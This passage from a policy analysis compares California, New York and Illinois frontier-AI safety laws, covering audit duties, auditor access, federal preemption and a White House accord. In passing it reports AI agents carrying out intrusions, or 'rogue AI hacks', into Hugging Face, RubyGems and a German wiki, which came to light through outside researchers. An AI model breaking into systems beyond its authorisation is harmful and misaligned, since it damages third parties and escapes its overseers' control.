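The July attack changed some positions. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener called the failure to cover the attack a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's motives may be mixed, because a company of its size can afford to comply with stricter rules more easily than a smaller competitor can. Still, its request makes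 it harder to argue that the leading developers could not cope with a broader reporting duty.

### Audits and outside investigators

Illinois restored one of the provisions that California had dropped, a requirement for independent audits of frontier developers. It is the first state to require them, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York require a developer's safety plan to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but neither state's law gives those third parties a right of access.

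Outside investigators there depend on the company's cooperation. METR and Redwood Research, for example, worked on OpenAI's terms when they examined the Hugging Face attack. Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI disclosed its agents' intrusions into RubyGems and a German wiki only after outside researchers had uncovered them. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose them.

In Illinois, an auditor will have a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

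But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and forbid copying or note-taking. Even the state's copy of the report may be redacted to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety plans and transparency, so an auditor could correctly certify that a developer had followed a weak plan.

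Even so, an auditor who reads internal records could find warnings like those OpenAI received in May and June 2026, and compare the company's response with the commitments in its plan. The audit duty does not begin until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm expects the three state laws together to work as a national standard, since developers offer the same models across the country. If so, Illinois would set the national standard for audits.

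### The federal position

The states acted largely because Congress had not. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, the Springfield Business Journal reported. Federal politicians had spent much of the previous year trying to restrain the states. One attempt, a moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, failed in July 2025 when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

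President Trump then tried to discourage such laws with an executive order that, according to IAPP, relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. New York enacted the RAISE Act anyway. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the federal government would have to persuade a court that the statute is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. Congress could override state laws directly, and by its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

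The state laws also let developers comply by following an equivalent federal standard. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reporting. Illinois also requires the federal standard to match its rules on risk assessment and independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A company that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates the state law.

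Congress has not passed such a standard. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require safety incidents to be reported. Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal law, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was imprecise and promised to rewrite it. A federal law could close the gap in near-miss reporting left by state laws, but if it overrode those laws and kept a similar threshold, the gap would apply nationwide.

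The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 the president and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

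On this timetable, auditors could start work a year before Illinois requires them. But the companies will hire them a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may at first have little to measure the companies against. No regulator can fine a company for breaking the Accord itself, though the Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deception.

The Accord in its present form is also unlikely to replace the state laws. All three states accept a federal substitute only if it includes incident reporting at least substantially equivalent to their own. Reuters describes commitments on safety teams, auditors and internal controls, but not incident reporting.
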